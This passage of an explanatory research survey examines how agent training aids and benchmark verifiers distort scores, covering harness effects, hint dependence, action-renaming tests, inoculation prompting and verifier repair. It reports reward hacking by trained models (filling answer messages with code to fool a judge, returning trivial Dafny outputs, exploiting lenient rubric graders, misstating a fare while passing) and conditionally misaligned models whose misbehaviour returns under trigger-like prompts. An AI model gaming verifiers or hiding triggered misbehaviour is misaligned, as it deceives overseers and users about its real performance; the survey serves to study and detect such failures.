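So between a quarter and a half of the headline gain remains when both agents use the benchmark's simple harness. Most of that remainder probably comes from the skills. Another agent, trained with the same kind of skills but only in the base harness, scored 52.2% on SWE-bench Verified. HarnessAdapt-RL led this agent by only 0.7 points over all three benchmarks in the base harness (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +2.3).

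Practising with the evolving tools seems to have taught the model mainly how to use those tools. The evolved harness added 4.8 points to HarnessAdapt-RL's score on SWE-bench Verified, but only 2.0 points to the score of the agent that had not trained with it. Over all three benchmarks, HarnessAdapt-RL's gain was 2.5 points larger (interval 1.0 to 4.2). The interval reflects variation between tasks but not between training runs, because the developers trained each agent only once.

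### How much the harness alone can change a score

The effect of a harness can be much larger than 5 points. Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness, keeping each benchmark's success criteria, and compared the new scores with the published ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score in the shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.3% | 61.4% |
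| BFCL multi-turn | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.0% | 38.6% |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

The shared harness raised some scores and lowered others, and on τ-bench's retail tasks it reversed the order of the two models. One cause is the format of tool calls. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, largely because the original text format had produced many calls that the software couldn't read. On a safety benchmark, however, Llama-3.1-70B's share of safe interactions fell from 31.2% to 21.0%, apparently because better-functioning calls let more of its unsafe actions succeed.

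Zhu and colleagues did not rerun the original harnesses, so the differences may also reflect changes to the models or other settings. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* makes a cleaner comparison because it tested the same weights in both harnesses under the same limits. The harness changed scores by 2.0 to 7.7 points, which is still large compared with many of the gains that developers report for training aids.

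These effects also limit what a leaderboard comparison can show about an agent trained with aids. Hu and colleagues point out that their SEAL-trained 7-billion-parameter agent, at 40.25%, passes Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they list at 36.25%. But Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 61.4% in Zhu and colleagues' harness, and nobody has reported a score for the SEAL-trained agent in that harness. The comparison between the SEAL-trained agent and the one trained with plain GRPO doesn't have this problem, because Hu and colleagues tested both with the same prompts, tools and limits.

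## Testing whether the agent still depends on the removed help

To test how much an agent still relies on the removed help, and what it learned from it, researchers can bring the help back after training, or replace it with something misleading, and see how the score changes. An unaided score alone doesn't measure either.

### Correct, absent and shuffled hints

Phan and colleagues ran such a test on two models. One had the full reference solution available throughout training. The other trained with RGPO, which gives hints only on problems the model has failed and then trains it to answer without them. Both models answered mathematics problems with images under three conditions: with a correct worked solution, with no solution, and with a shuffled solution and a note that the model could use it if it was helpful.

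| Hint in the test | Trained with full hints | Trained with RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| None | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Shuffled | 20.4% | 25.5% |

The model trained on full hints is ahead by 1.4 points when given correct hints but behind by 4.8 without hints. A developer who reported only the aided score would therefore choose the worse model for any test without hints. The aided score also makes both models look far better than they are, because a worked solution contains the answer, which the model only has to copy.

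The last row is weak evidence that RGPO makes a model more resistant to bad hints, though Phan and colleagues interpret it that way. Shuffled hints lowered the full-hint model's score by 13.2 points from its unaided score, and the RGPO model's by 12.9. RGPO's lead in the last row is therefore mostly the lead it already had without hints.

The comparison also lacks a score for the model before training. A correct solution would help almost any model, so a large gap between aided and unaided scores doesn't prove that training caused dependence. The change in the gap is more informative. Suppose a cue about airport codes raises an untrained agent's success on flight tasks from 10% to 30%. Here are two possible results of training:

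| Agent | Without the cue | With the cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Trained, first case | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Trained, second case | 15% | 70% | 55 points |

In the first case, the agent improved and the cue helps it as much as before. In the second, most of the improvement appears only when the cue is present. This comparison uses the previous section's two-by-two table, with a training aid in place of a harness. Adding a column for misleading cues would also test whether the agent follows advice blindly.

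Dependence can also destroy a model's existing skills. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the untrained model solved easy problems about 23% to 63% of the time, depending on the number of decisions. Plain GRPO raised the average on easy problems to 99.1%. A model trained only with the full solution in its prompt fell to 1.0%, the rate expected from guessing among 100 answers. It had learned to read the answer from the hint and no longer worked through even the easy problems.

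Developers may be able to spot this before the test. When Phan and colleagues trained a real model with full hints, its reward rose quickly while its responses shrank to a few tokens. A model that gets high rewards for very short answers to hard problems is probably copying.

### What Feedback-Enriched Environments left in the weights

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) instead questioned the trained model about the help itself in *Environments as Scaffold*, their paper on Feedback-Enriched Environments. They trained Qwen3 models on BFCL for 200 steps, adding help at random about half the time. For the first 100 steps, the help was a suggested call after the user's request, such as opening a certain folder before searching for a file, and for the last 100 it was extra information in the tools' replies.

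For the file-system tools, this extra information included the current absolute path. The standard tools return less, and often nothing. Yuan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about what eight commands, such as those for creating, moving and deleting files, would return. The options were the standard reply and the enriched one. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model on these questions every ten steps during the later part of training and recorded the probability it gave each option.

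Even in the standard environment, the model trained with enriched replies gave the enriched option a steadily higher probability, while a model trained without them continued to favour the standard reply. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agent had absorbed the information into its weights and was not just using it as a temporary hint.

The experiment shows that the model's weights retained information about the enriched replies, but that information may not be useful. The model had learned what its training environment looked like, and the enriched option is the wrong answer in the standard environment, where the tools don't return the path. An agent that expects every command to report the current folder could even do worse when they don't.

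It would be more useful to ask the agent which folder it is in after a series of commands. It can answer correctly only if it keeps track of the path itself, which is the skill the extra information was supposed to teach. The existing questions also cover only the enriched replies, so they don't show whether the agent still depends on the suggested calls from the first half of training.

### A side effect on tasks with missing information

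The unaided scores are better evidence that the training helped. Yuan and colleagues trained models of two sizes with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, then tested all the agents in the standard environments. Across BFCL and a set of simulated science experiments, agents trained in the enriched environments scored an average of 2.82 points higher than agents trained in the standard ones.

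The average hides a loss. With DAPO, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41% on BFCL's Missing Parameters category after standard training but only 34% after enriched training. On the Base category, the same change in training raised its score from 61% to 71%. Averaging over the three algorithms shows where the help was useful:

| BFCL category | Change for the 4B model | Change for the 8B model |
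|---|---|---|
| Base | +6.7 points | +4.3 points |
| Long Context | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Missing Functions | +7.7 | −1.0 |
| Missing Parameters | −4.0 | +2.7 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the agents became too ready to follow cues. An agent that always gets a suggested next step may stop checking whether it makes sense. In the flight task, for example, an agent that has practised with suggested calls might set a spending limit without asking the user for the missing amount.

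The pattern fits this explanation only partly. All three 4B agents lost points on Missing Parameters (2, 7 and 3), but they gained on Missing Functions, where the agent also has to notice that it can't yet do what the user wants. The 8B model shows the opposite pattern. The losses also involve few tasks, since each category seems to have about 100 test examples, which makes a 7-point drop about 7 tasks.

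The logs could show whether this explanation is right. If it is, agents trained in the enriched environments should invent values more often in turns where a value is missing, and they should ask the user fewer questions.

SEAL had no such loss, but its benefit was smallest in the same category. Averaged over three models, SEAL agents beat plain GRPO by 10.3 points on Missing Functions and 5.7 points on Missing Parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller on Missing Parameters because the agent has to recognize a missing value from the user's words, and SEAL's cues about tool schemas help less with that. A single average over all four categories would hide both results.

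### PIPE: renaming the actions

Even with every aid removed, the agent still uses the tool names and call formats it saw in training. It could have learned to issue a certain command when a task contains certain words, without learning what the command does. The ordinary test can't detect this because the same command works there too.

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) test for this dependence with a method called PIPE. PIPE renames the actions without changing the tasks, what each action does, or what the agent observes. Each environment gets two new versions, one that uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and one that uses meaningless symbols. The agent can still work out what to do because the prompt describes every action in detail.

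Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym collections. They were mainly interested in agents trained by *trajectory-SFT*, or supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, in which a strong model completes many tasks and a weaker model then trains to reproduce its recorded rollouts. These rollouts repeat the same action names many times.

Some of the drops were large. In WebShop, where the agent buys products from a simulated online store, AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on these rollouts, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 respectively.

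This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to the rollouts. AgentLM is based on the older Llama 2, which may be worse at following unfamiliar instructions. The symbols can also be hard in themselves. GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, but only to 34.2 with synonyms.

The AgentGym experiments are more convincing because Gu and colleagues tested the same models before and after training. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the two renamed versions averaged:

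| Environment | Names | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Original | 46.0 | 51.0 | +5.0 |
| | New | 49.5 | 37.0 | −12.5 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Original | 60.1 | 86.2 | +26.1 |
| | New | 53.0 | 63.3 | +10.3 |
| WebShop | Original | 10.8 | 86.4 | +75.7 |
| | New | 13.9 | 82.6 | +68.6 |

In WebShop, the model kept about 90% of its gain when tested with new names, so it had mostly learned how to shop. In SciWorld, it kept about 40%. In ALFWorld, training raised the model's score under the original names but lowered it under new ones. As with Phan and colleagues' hints, the ranking of the two models depends on the test.

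The trained agents failed because they kept using the old action names. In WebShop, one agent kept writing "click" after the command had become "press", even though the environment returned a message each time saying that only the new actions were valid. In ALFWorld, another kept trying to "go to" objects after the command had become "navigate to". Untrained models almost never used the old names, which is unsurprising because the prompt didn't mention them.

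To measure the habit directly, Gu and colleagues also built environments where the old name and a synonym both work. They count how often the agent uses each one and compute its *Interface Reliance*:

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + 1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + 1}\right)$$

Here K is the number of tasks, and the two counts are the calls to each name in task k. Suppose an agent uses the old name seven times and the new one once in the first task, and each name once in the second. The ratios are (7+1)/(1+1) = 4 and (1+1)/(1+1) = 1, so the IR, their geometric mean, is 2. An IR of 1 means no preference. Because agents may favour whichever name comes first in the prompt, Gu and colleagues run every task with both orders and average the counts.

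Training on rollouts raised Gemma3-4B's IR in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65. In WebShop, the AgentLM agents had an IR close to 1, but their scores collapsed when the old names stopped working. An agent may have no preference between two names when both work and still fail when only the new one does. IR is also 1 if the agent uses neither name, so it is best read together with the scores.

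Dependence on names can rise and fall during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recorded rollouts for eight epochs and tested it after each one. On a set of database tasks, the score with the original names rose at first while the scores with new names fell. The scores with new names recovered with more training. A developer who ran only the original test would have seen steady progress and might have stopped training when the model depended most on the original names.

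The preprint of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* says that trajectory-SFT "inherently induces" such shortcuts. The conference abstract claims only that it can amplify them, and that the sharp drops occur in several environments. The weaker claim fits the data better, since some trained agents lost little or no performance. All the fine-tuned agents in these experiments learned from recorded rollouts. Agents trained with GRPO may behave differently because they choose their own actions, but they too see the same tool names throughout training.

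PIPE would be easy to apply to BFCL. A developer could rename the flight-price tool, keep its description, and have the verifier treat the new name as the old one. The result would show whether the agent's BFCL score reflects an understanding of the tools, but it would not itself be a BFCL score, because the original protocol includes the original names.

### SEAL on benchmarks it did not train on

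A more common check is to test the agent on another benchmark. Hu and colleagues took the Qwen2.5-7B agents they had trained on BFCL V3 and tested them, without further training, on two new parts of BFCL V4 and the three domains of τ²-bench:

| Test | Untrained | Plain GRPO | SEAL | SEAL's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 web search | 6.50% | 7.50% | 9.50% | 2.00 points |
| BFCL V4 memory | 11.83% | 13.02% | 15.92% | 2.90 |
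| τ²-bench retail | 16.67% | 19.30% | 26.32% | 7.02 |
| τ²-bench airline | 20.00% | 20.00% | 22.00% | 2.00 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 11.67% | 12.28% | 14.04% | 1.76 |

SEAL is ahead on every part, and with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B it still matches or beats plain GRPO on each one. None of these tools appeared in training, so the agent must have learned something general, such as checking the current state before changing it, and not just memorized calls.

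Most of the leads are small, though. The scores are consistent with 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so SEAL's lead is eight tasks in retail and one in airline. Retail accounts for about two-thirds of the average lead on τ²-bench.

Transfer is also a weaker test of dependence than the others in this section because it changes the tools and tasks as well as removing the cues. SEAL's average lead is 9.50 points on BFCL V3 but only 2.45 on BFCL V4, and its lead on τ²-bench is also much smaller. Perhaps the agent's new habits suit only BFCL V3's tools, or perhaps the new tasks are so hard for a model of this size that better habits rarely lead to success. We can't tell from a low transfer score which explanation is right, and neither involves the missing cues.

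Good transfer doesn't rule out dependence either. An agent could learn some general skills and still rely on SEAL's recovery messages for others. To measure this dependence, a developer would need to test the same checkpoint on the same BFCL tasks with SEAL's cues, without them, and with cues meant for other errors. The developer would also need to run the same three tests on the untrained model.

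### Inoculation prompting: when dependence is the goal

In one kind of safety training, developers *want* a behaviour to depend on the prompt. Training data often contains behaviour that a model shouldn't copy, such as code that passes a visible test by cheating. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompt telling the model to behave this way. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction. At test time, developers remove the instruction and hope the behaviour disappears too.

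*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming problems. Every solution in the training data passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. A model trained normally on this data learned to do the same. A model trained on the same solutions, but with prompts that explicitly asked for code that works only on the given test, cheated less under a normal prompt and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tested, it even did better than before training.

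The instruction has to match the behaviour. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

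*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Tan and colleagues with the same main title, applies the method to *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of models trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour for three datasets.

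These results come from tests under ordinary prompts, where developers want the model to behave well. But if the method works by tying the misbehaviour to a prompt, the misbehaviour is still in the model, and other prompts might trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that, on three datasets, inoculated models behaved well under standard tests but misbehaved when the inoculation prompt was used again. Harmless prompts with a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning also triggered the misbehaviour.

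Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in other remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On the standard test, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when they told it in the system prompt to write its answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

A larger test with plain prompts would not have found this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its replies to prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, and never otherwise. A million plain test questions would turn up no misbehaviour. But if one real conversation in a thousand contains a prompt like the inoculation prompt, a million conversations would produce about 200 bad replies.

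The remaining risk depends on how the model was trained. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misbehaviour when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, though it didn't disappear. They expect both features in the reinforcement learning where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting for its production models.

Later work has tried to tie the behaviour to something users would never write. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token that appears only in training prompts. It reports that misbehaviour rose under all three of the new test prompts, none of which contained the token. Replacing the token with ordinary English synonyms also often brought the behaviour back, though how much varied widely between training runs.

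Adding a password narrows the trigger somewhat better. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the inoculation prompt with the correct password produced more of the unwanted behaviour than any tested alternative, but some misbehaviour remained with a wrong password or none.

Testers therefore need to choose and try prompts that resemble the removed one. The opposite-meaning prompts show that it is hard to tell from reading two prompts whether a model will treat them as similar. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes before it starts to reply. Prompts whose hidden states were closer to those of the inoculation prompt brought back more of the behaviour, and this measure predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

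The same idea could help with training aids, for example by finding ordinary error messages that an agent treats like the cues it had in training. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. It also ranks only the prompts it is given, so it will miss any trigger that testers leave out.

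## What a fixed verifier guarantees and where it errs

Every unaided score depends on the benchmark's verifier. If developers leave the verifier unchanged, they judge all agents by the same rule and can't relax it to suit their own method. Without a fixed verifier, SEAL's developers could have raised their score by counting the flight task as a success once the agent found the fare, regardless of how it handled the currency.

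A fixed rule can still be wrong. A *false acceptance* passes a failed attempt, and a *false rejection* fails a correct one. Suppose an agent truly succeeds at rate s, and the verifier accepts a share f of its failed attempts and rejects a share m of its correct ones. The reported score is then

$$\text{score} = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

If a verifier accepts a fraction f of failed attempts and rejects a fraction m of successful ones, and these rates are the same for two agents with true success rates s₁ and s₂, their reported scores differ by (s₁ − s₂)(1 − m − f). With both error rates at 5%, a true lead of 10 points is reported as 9, so the better agent stays ahead. The formula applies only if both agents have the same error rates, and using one verifier for both doesn't ensure that.

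### One rule, unequal errors

LegalBench, a collection of legal-reasoning tests, includes 96 questions that ask for an amount of tax. Its scorer deletes decimal points before reading the number, so it turns a correct answer of $259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and marks it wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, fixed this error and a smaller one involving answers of zero, then rescored the saved answers of three models. The number of accepted answers rose from 8 to 91 for Haiku 5.5, from 9 to 87 for GPT6 Luna and from 8 to 88 for Gemma 4 31B.

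The error affected the three models about equally because they behaved similarly. A model that rounded to whole dollars would have avoided most of it, so a training aid that taught rounding could have raised a model's score by about 80 points without improving its tax reasoning.

Errors can also come from the way developers call a verifier. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the scoring function resets the simulated database, carries out the reference solution to find the correct final state, and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own software computes the score correctly because it records the agent's state first and doesn't look at the database again. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) used a separate harness that scored each conversation after it ended. By then the database held the reference solution's final state, so even an agent that did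 nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded tool calls of all 4,320 conversations on clean databases. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and each of the four agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points. All four had faced the same faulty procedure, but it had inflated some scores more than others. On the clean databases, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, 8.8 points behind the new leader, Qwen3.7-Plus (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6).

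### How training can learn the verifier's errors

The error rates are especially likely to change when the same verifier supplies both the training reward and the test score, as BFCL's does for SEAL and plain GRPO. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 30% throughout training and the verifier accepts every correct attempt. The agent gradually finds ways to get failed attempts accepted:

| Training step | True success | Failed attempts accepted | Reported score |
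|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 31.4% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% | 37.0% |
| 200 | 30% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 300 | 30% | 40% | 58.0% |

The score rises by 26.6 points although the agent does no better work. By the end, nearly half of its reported successes are false.

GRPO can speed this up on hard tasks. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of eight failed rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single real success would get. False acceptances therefore have the most influence on the tasks where the agent is least likely to succeed.

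Testing on new tasks doesn't expose the problem, because the same trick works on them. Removing the training aids doesn't expose it either. A matched baseline helps more, since it trains against the same verifier and can learn the same tricks. Subtracting its score removes the inflation that both agents share, but the comparison is still misleading if an aid leads one agent to a trick that the other never tries.

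BFCL's rules allow such tricks. Extra calls aren't penalized as long as the state matches, so an agent could learn to run every lookup it can think of. Neither the state check nor the response check covers the agent's message to the user, so an agent could find a fare of 220, tell the user it is 320 and still pass.

### Testing the verifier itself

Researchers usually measure a verifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with human ones. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, reports such a test for the verifier of Gaia2, a benchmark in which agents use the apps on a simulated phone.

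This verifier ignores lookups and checks only *write actions*, such as sending an email or booking a cab. The agent must use the same write tools as the reference solution, the same number of times. The verifier then pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Code compares arguments that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answers, and a language model judges free text. The verifier also checks the order of the actions and, where it matters, their timing.

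The developers collected 450 rollouts, labelled each by hand as a success or a failure, and ran two verifiers on them. The alternative was a plain judge, in which the same language model received all the actions and criteria at once:

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Accepted rollouts that were real successes | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
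| Plain model judge | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that about a third of the rollouts were real successes. The plain judge therefore accepted roughly a third of the failures, while the ARE verifier accepted fewer than 1%. An agent trained against the plain judge would have been rewarded for many failed rollouts and could have learned to repeat them.

The developers also altered reference solutions, making some changes that should affect the verdict and some that should not, and checked that the verifier responded correctly. These tests are quick but cover only errors that somebody has thought of.

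In early reinforcement learning experiments, an agent exploited a flaw in Gaia2's verifier that nobody had found. In Gaia2's search tasks, the only write action is the final message with the answer. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the language model judging the text accepted it. The developers added a check on message style, which stopped the trick in later experiments. A verifier's high agreement on ordinary rollouts therefore doesn't show how it will perform on rollouts from an agent trained against it.

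A third kind of test checks the verifier's code and answer keys for defects. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, built valid and invalid solutions for 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and ran each benchmark's own verifier on them. They repeated runs to check for inconsistent verdicts. They also disabled the verifier's conditions one at a time to make sure the verdict on at least one test solution depended on each.

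Yin and colleagues excluded 45 tasks because of defects in the original benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks excluded | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 37 of 37 | In 35 tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passed |
| BFCL | 5 of 50 | The answer key conflicted with the rules on leaving out arguments that have default values |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 of 50 | The software misread test output and gave full credit for an empty report |

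Training could exploit an error such as counting skipped tests as passed, since an agent might learn to get difficult tests skipped. The BFCL tasks in this sample check the calls directly rather than comparing simulated worlds, so their 10% defect rate may not apply to the multi-turn set.

### A rising reward and a flat panel score

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a model learns a verifier's errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. A language model decided which items an answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of those items.

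The runs differed only in the subject and in the model used as the training verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores were never used as rewards. Any gap between the training verifier's score and the panel's score therefore came from the verifiers, not the rubric.

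Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items that the training verifier had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of those items that all three panel members rejected:

| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
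| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel disagreed with about two-thirds of the credit the model was newly getting. The same pattern appeared in larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and on HealthBench, a separate medical test. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

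Many of the wrongly credited answers satisfied only part of an item, such as one of two required facts. In others, the verifier credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only the model in training. They put the rubric in its prompt and sample ten answers per question. They then compare how probable the model finds each answer o with and without the rubric:

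$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. This *self-internalization gap* is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it. In both runs with the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and in one or both it widened again. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, and the correlation between the gap and the panel score was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run.

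The warning sign is promising, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, and the panel consists of language models. For an agent on BFCL, the closest equivalent to a rubric would be the reference calls, and the gap may behave differently there.

A better verifier also didn't ensure that answers favored under the rubric were better overall. After the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

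### A correct proof of the wrong property

In that last comparison, the errors came more from the rubric than from the judges. The difference between these two sources of error is clearest in formal verification, where a program checks a mathematical proof and practically never makes a mistake. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. The reward was 1 for a program that passed the proof check, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

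The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems at each checkpoint. The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be zero or more. The model returned 0 every time, and the verifier correctly accepted it. Another problem's specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model just called it.

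Tan distinguishes a *raw pass*, in which the verifier accepts the program, from a *strict success*, in which the model has also left the specification intact and used no commands that switch off checking. The *hack rate* is the share of raw passes that aren't strict successes. It includes passes where the model tampered with the specification, but not the cowbell answer, which tampers with nothing. Someone has to compare the specification with the original task to catch that answer.

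Tan therefore had another language model grade a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness to the original problem, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149. Training on these raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filtered tasks were also harder and used a different answer format, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first gain was empty. Five problems are also too few to estimate this.

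### Repairing a verifier without breaking comparisons

Correcting an error in a benchmark's verifier makes new scores more meaningful but no longer comparable with published ones. Leaving the error in place keeps scores comparable, but the verifier continues to reward the wrong thing. Developers who correct a verifier while testing their own method may also mainly notice the errors that lower their agent's score.

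Maintainers usually publish a repaired verifier as a new version and rescore every agent in the comparison. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did this in 2026. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, fixed them in version 2.1, and compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). The biggest gain in Terminal-Bench's release notes (2026) was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. If a developer had compared that agent's new score with another agent's old one, the repair alone could have looked like a large improvement.

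Xiao and Cai point out that developers can apply a corrected answer key or scorer to saved responses, but need new responses if they change the task. In one set of tax problems, the reference program had skipped an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 reference answers. All three models' scores rose by different amounts, and Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 problems to 4.

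Terminal-Bench has since added this distinction to its version numbers. When the first number changes, developers must run their agents again. When the second changes, they must regrade saved attempts, and when only the third changes, old scores remain valid. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, never edits a published release and allows comparisons only between scores from the same release.

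BFCL's multi-turn tasks are easy to regrade because the user's messages follow a script and the verifier runs after the conversation. Gaia2 can be harder to regrade because, in one of its modes, the verifier runs after each turn and the next turn begins only if the agent passes. A false rejection then ends the conversation early, so there is no complete attempt to regrade.

Regrading also doesn't change what agents learned from the old verifier's rewards, which may include its errors. A fair comparison of training *methods* under the repaired verifier therefore requires retraining both agents. The regraded scores are still informative, since a lead that disappears after regrading probably depended on the old verifier's mistakes.

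Repairs to a benchmark also need checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that after repairs to a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, four of five scores rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. The paper recommends that a person approve each repair, because a repair can change what counts as success. The new scoring script for *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a repaired benchmark of data-engineering tasks, agreed with human judgment on all 20 database columns its developers checked.

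### A second verifier that training never sees

Developers can also look for learned errors directly by scoring the trained agent with a second verifier that wasn't used for rewards during training. If the agent has learned tricks that work only on the training verifier, its score will rise on that verifier and stay flat on the second. For BFCL, a second verifier could check whether the agent told the user the right fare.

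A second verifier is useful only if its errors differ from the first's. The weak and strong verifiers in the rubric study failed in similar ways, so a trick that fooled one might sometimes fool the other. The panel also missed what the rubric missed until Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric away. A second verifier stays independent only as long as developers don't use it to guide training.

Cost is the other obstacle. In the rubric study, a panel of three leading models judged every answer at every checkpoint. A verifier program written by a language model would be cheaper, but Yin and colleagues found that such programs are too strict. In their main comparison of 19 models, the verifiers written by the best-scoring model, GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. A second verifier that strict could penalize an agent for solving tasks in an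 unusual but correct way.

For a small benchmark, people can do the checking instead. SEAL's agent passed 161 of BFCL's 400 evaluation examples and the plain GRPO agent passed 123, a difference of 38. If false acceptances alone explained that lead, SEAL's agent would have at least 38 more of them than the GRPO agent. A few people could read all 284 successful rollouts to see whether it does.

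## Baselines that make a reported gain comparable

Even if a verifier made no mistakes, the size of a gain would still depend on which score the researchers subtract. Two groups have trained Qwen2.5-7B with Environment Tuning, the four-stage method that turns its hints off before training ends. Lu and colleagues, who developed it, report a gain of 29.92 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Hu and colleagues, who repeated the training as a comparison for SEAL, report 23.00. Yet the two trained agents scored almost the same:

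| Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL V3 multi-turn | Lu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.00% | 14.00% |
| Plain GRPO | 17.42% | 30.75% |
| Environment Tuning | 36.92% | 37.00% |
| Gain over the untrained model | 29.92 points | 23.00 points |
| Lead over plain GRPO | 19.50 points | 6.25 points |

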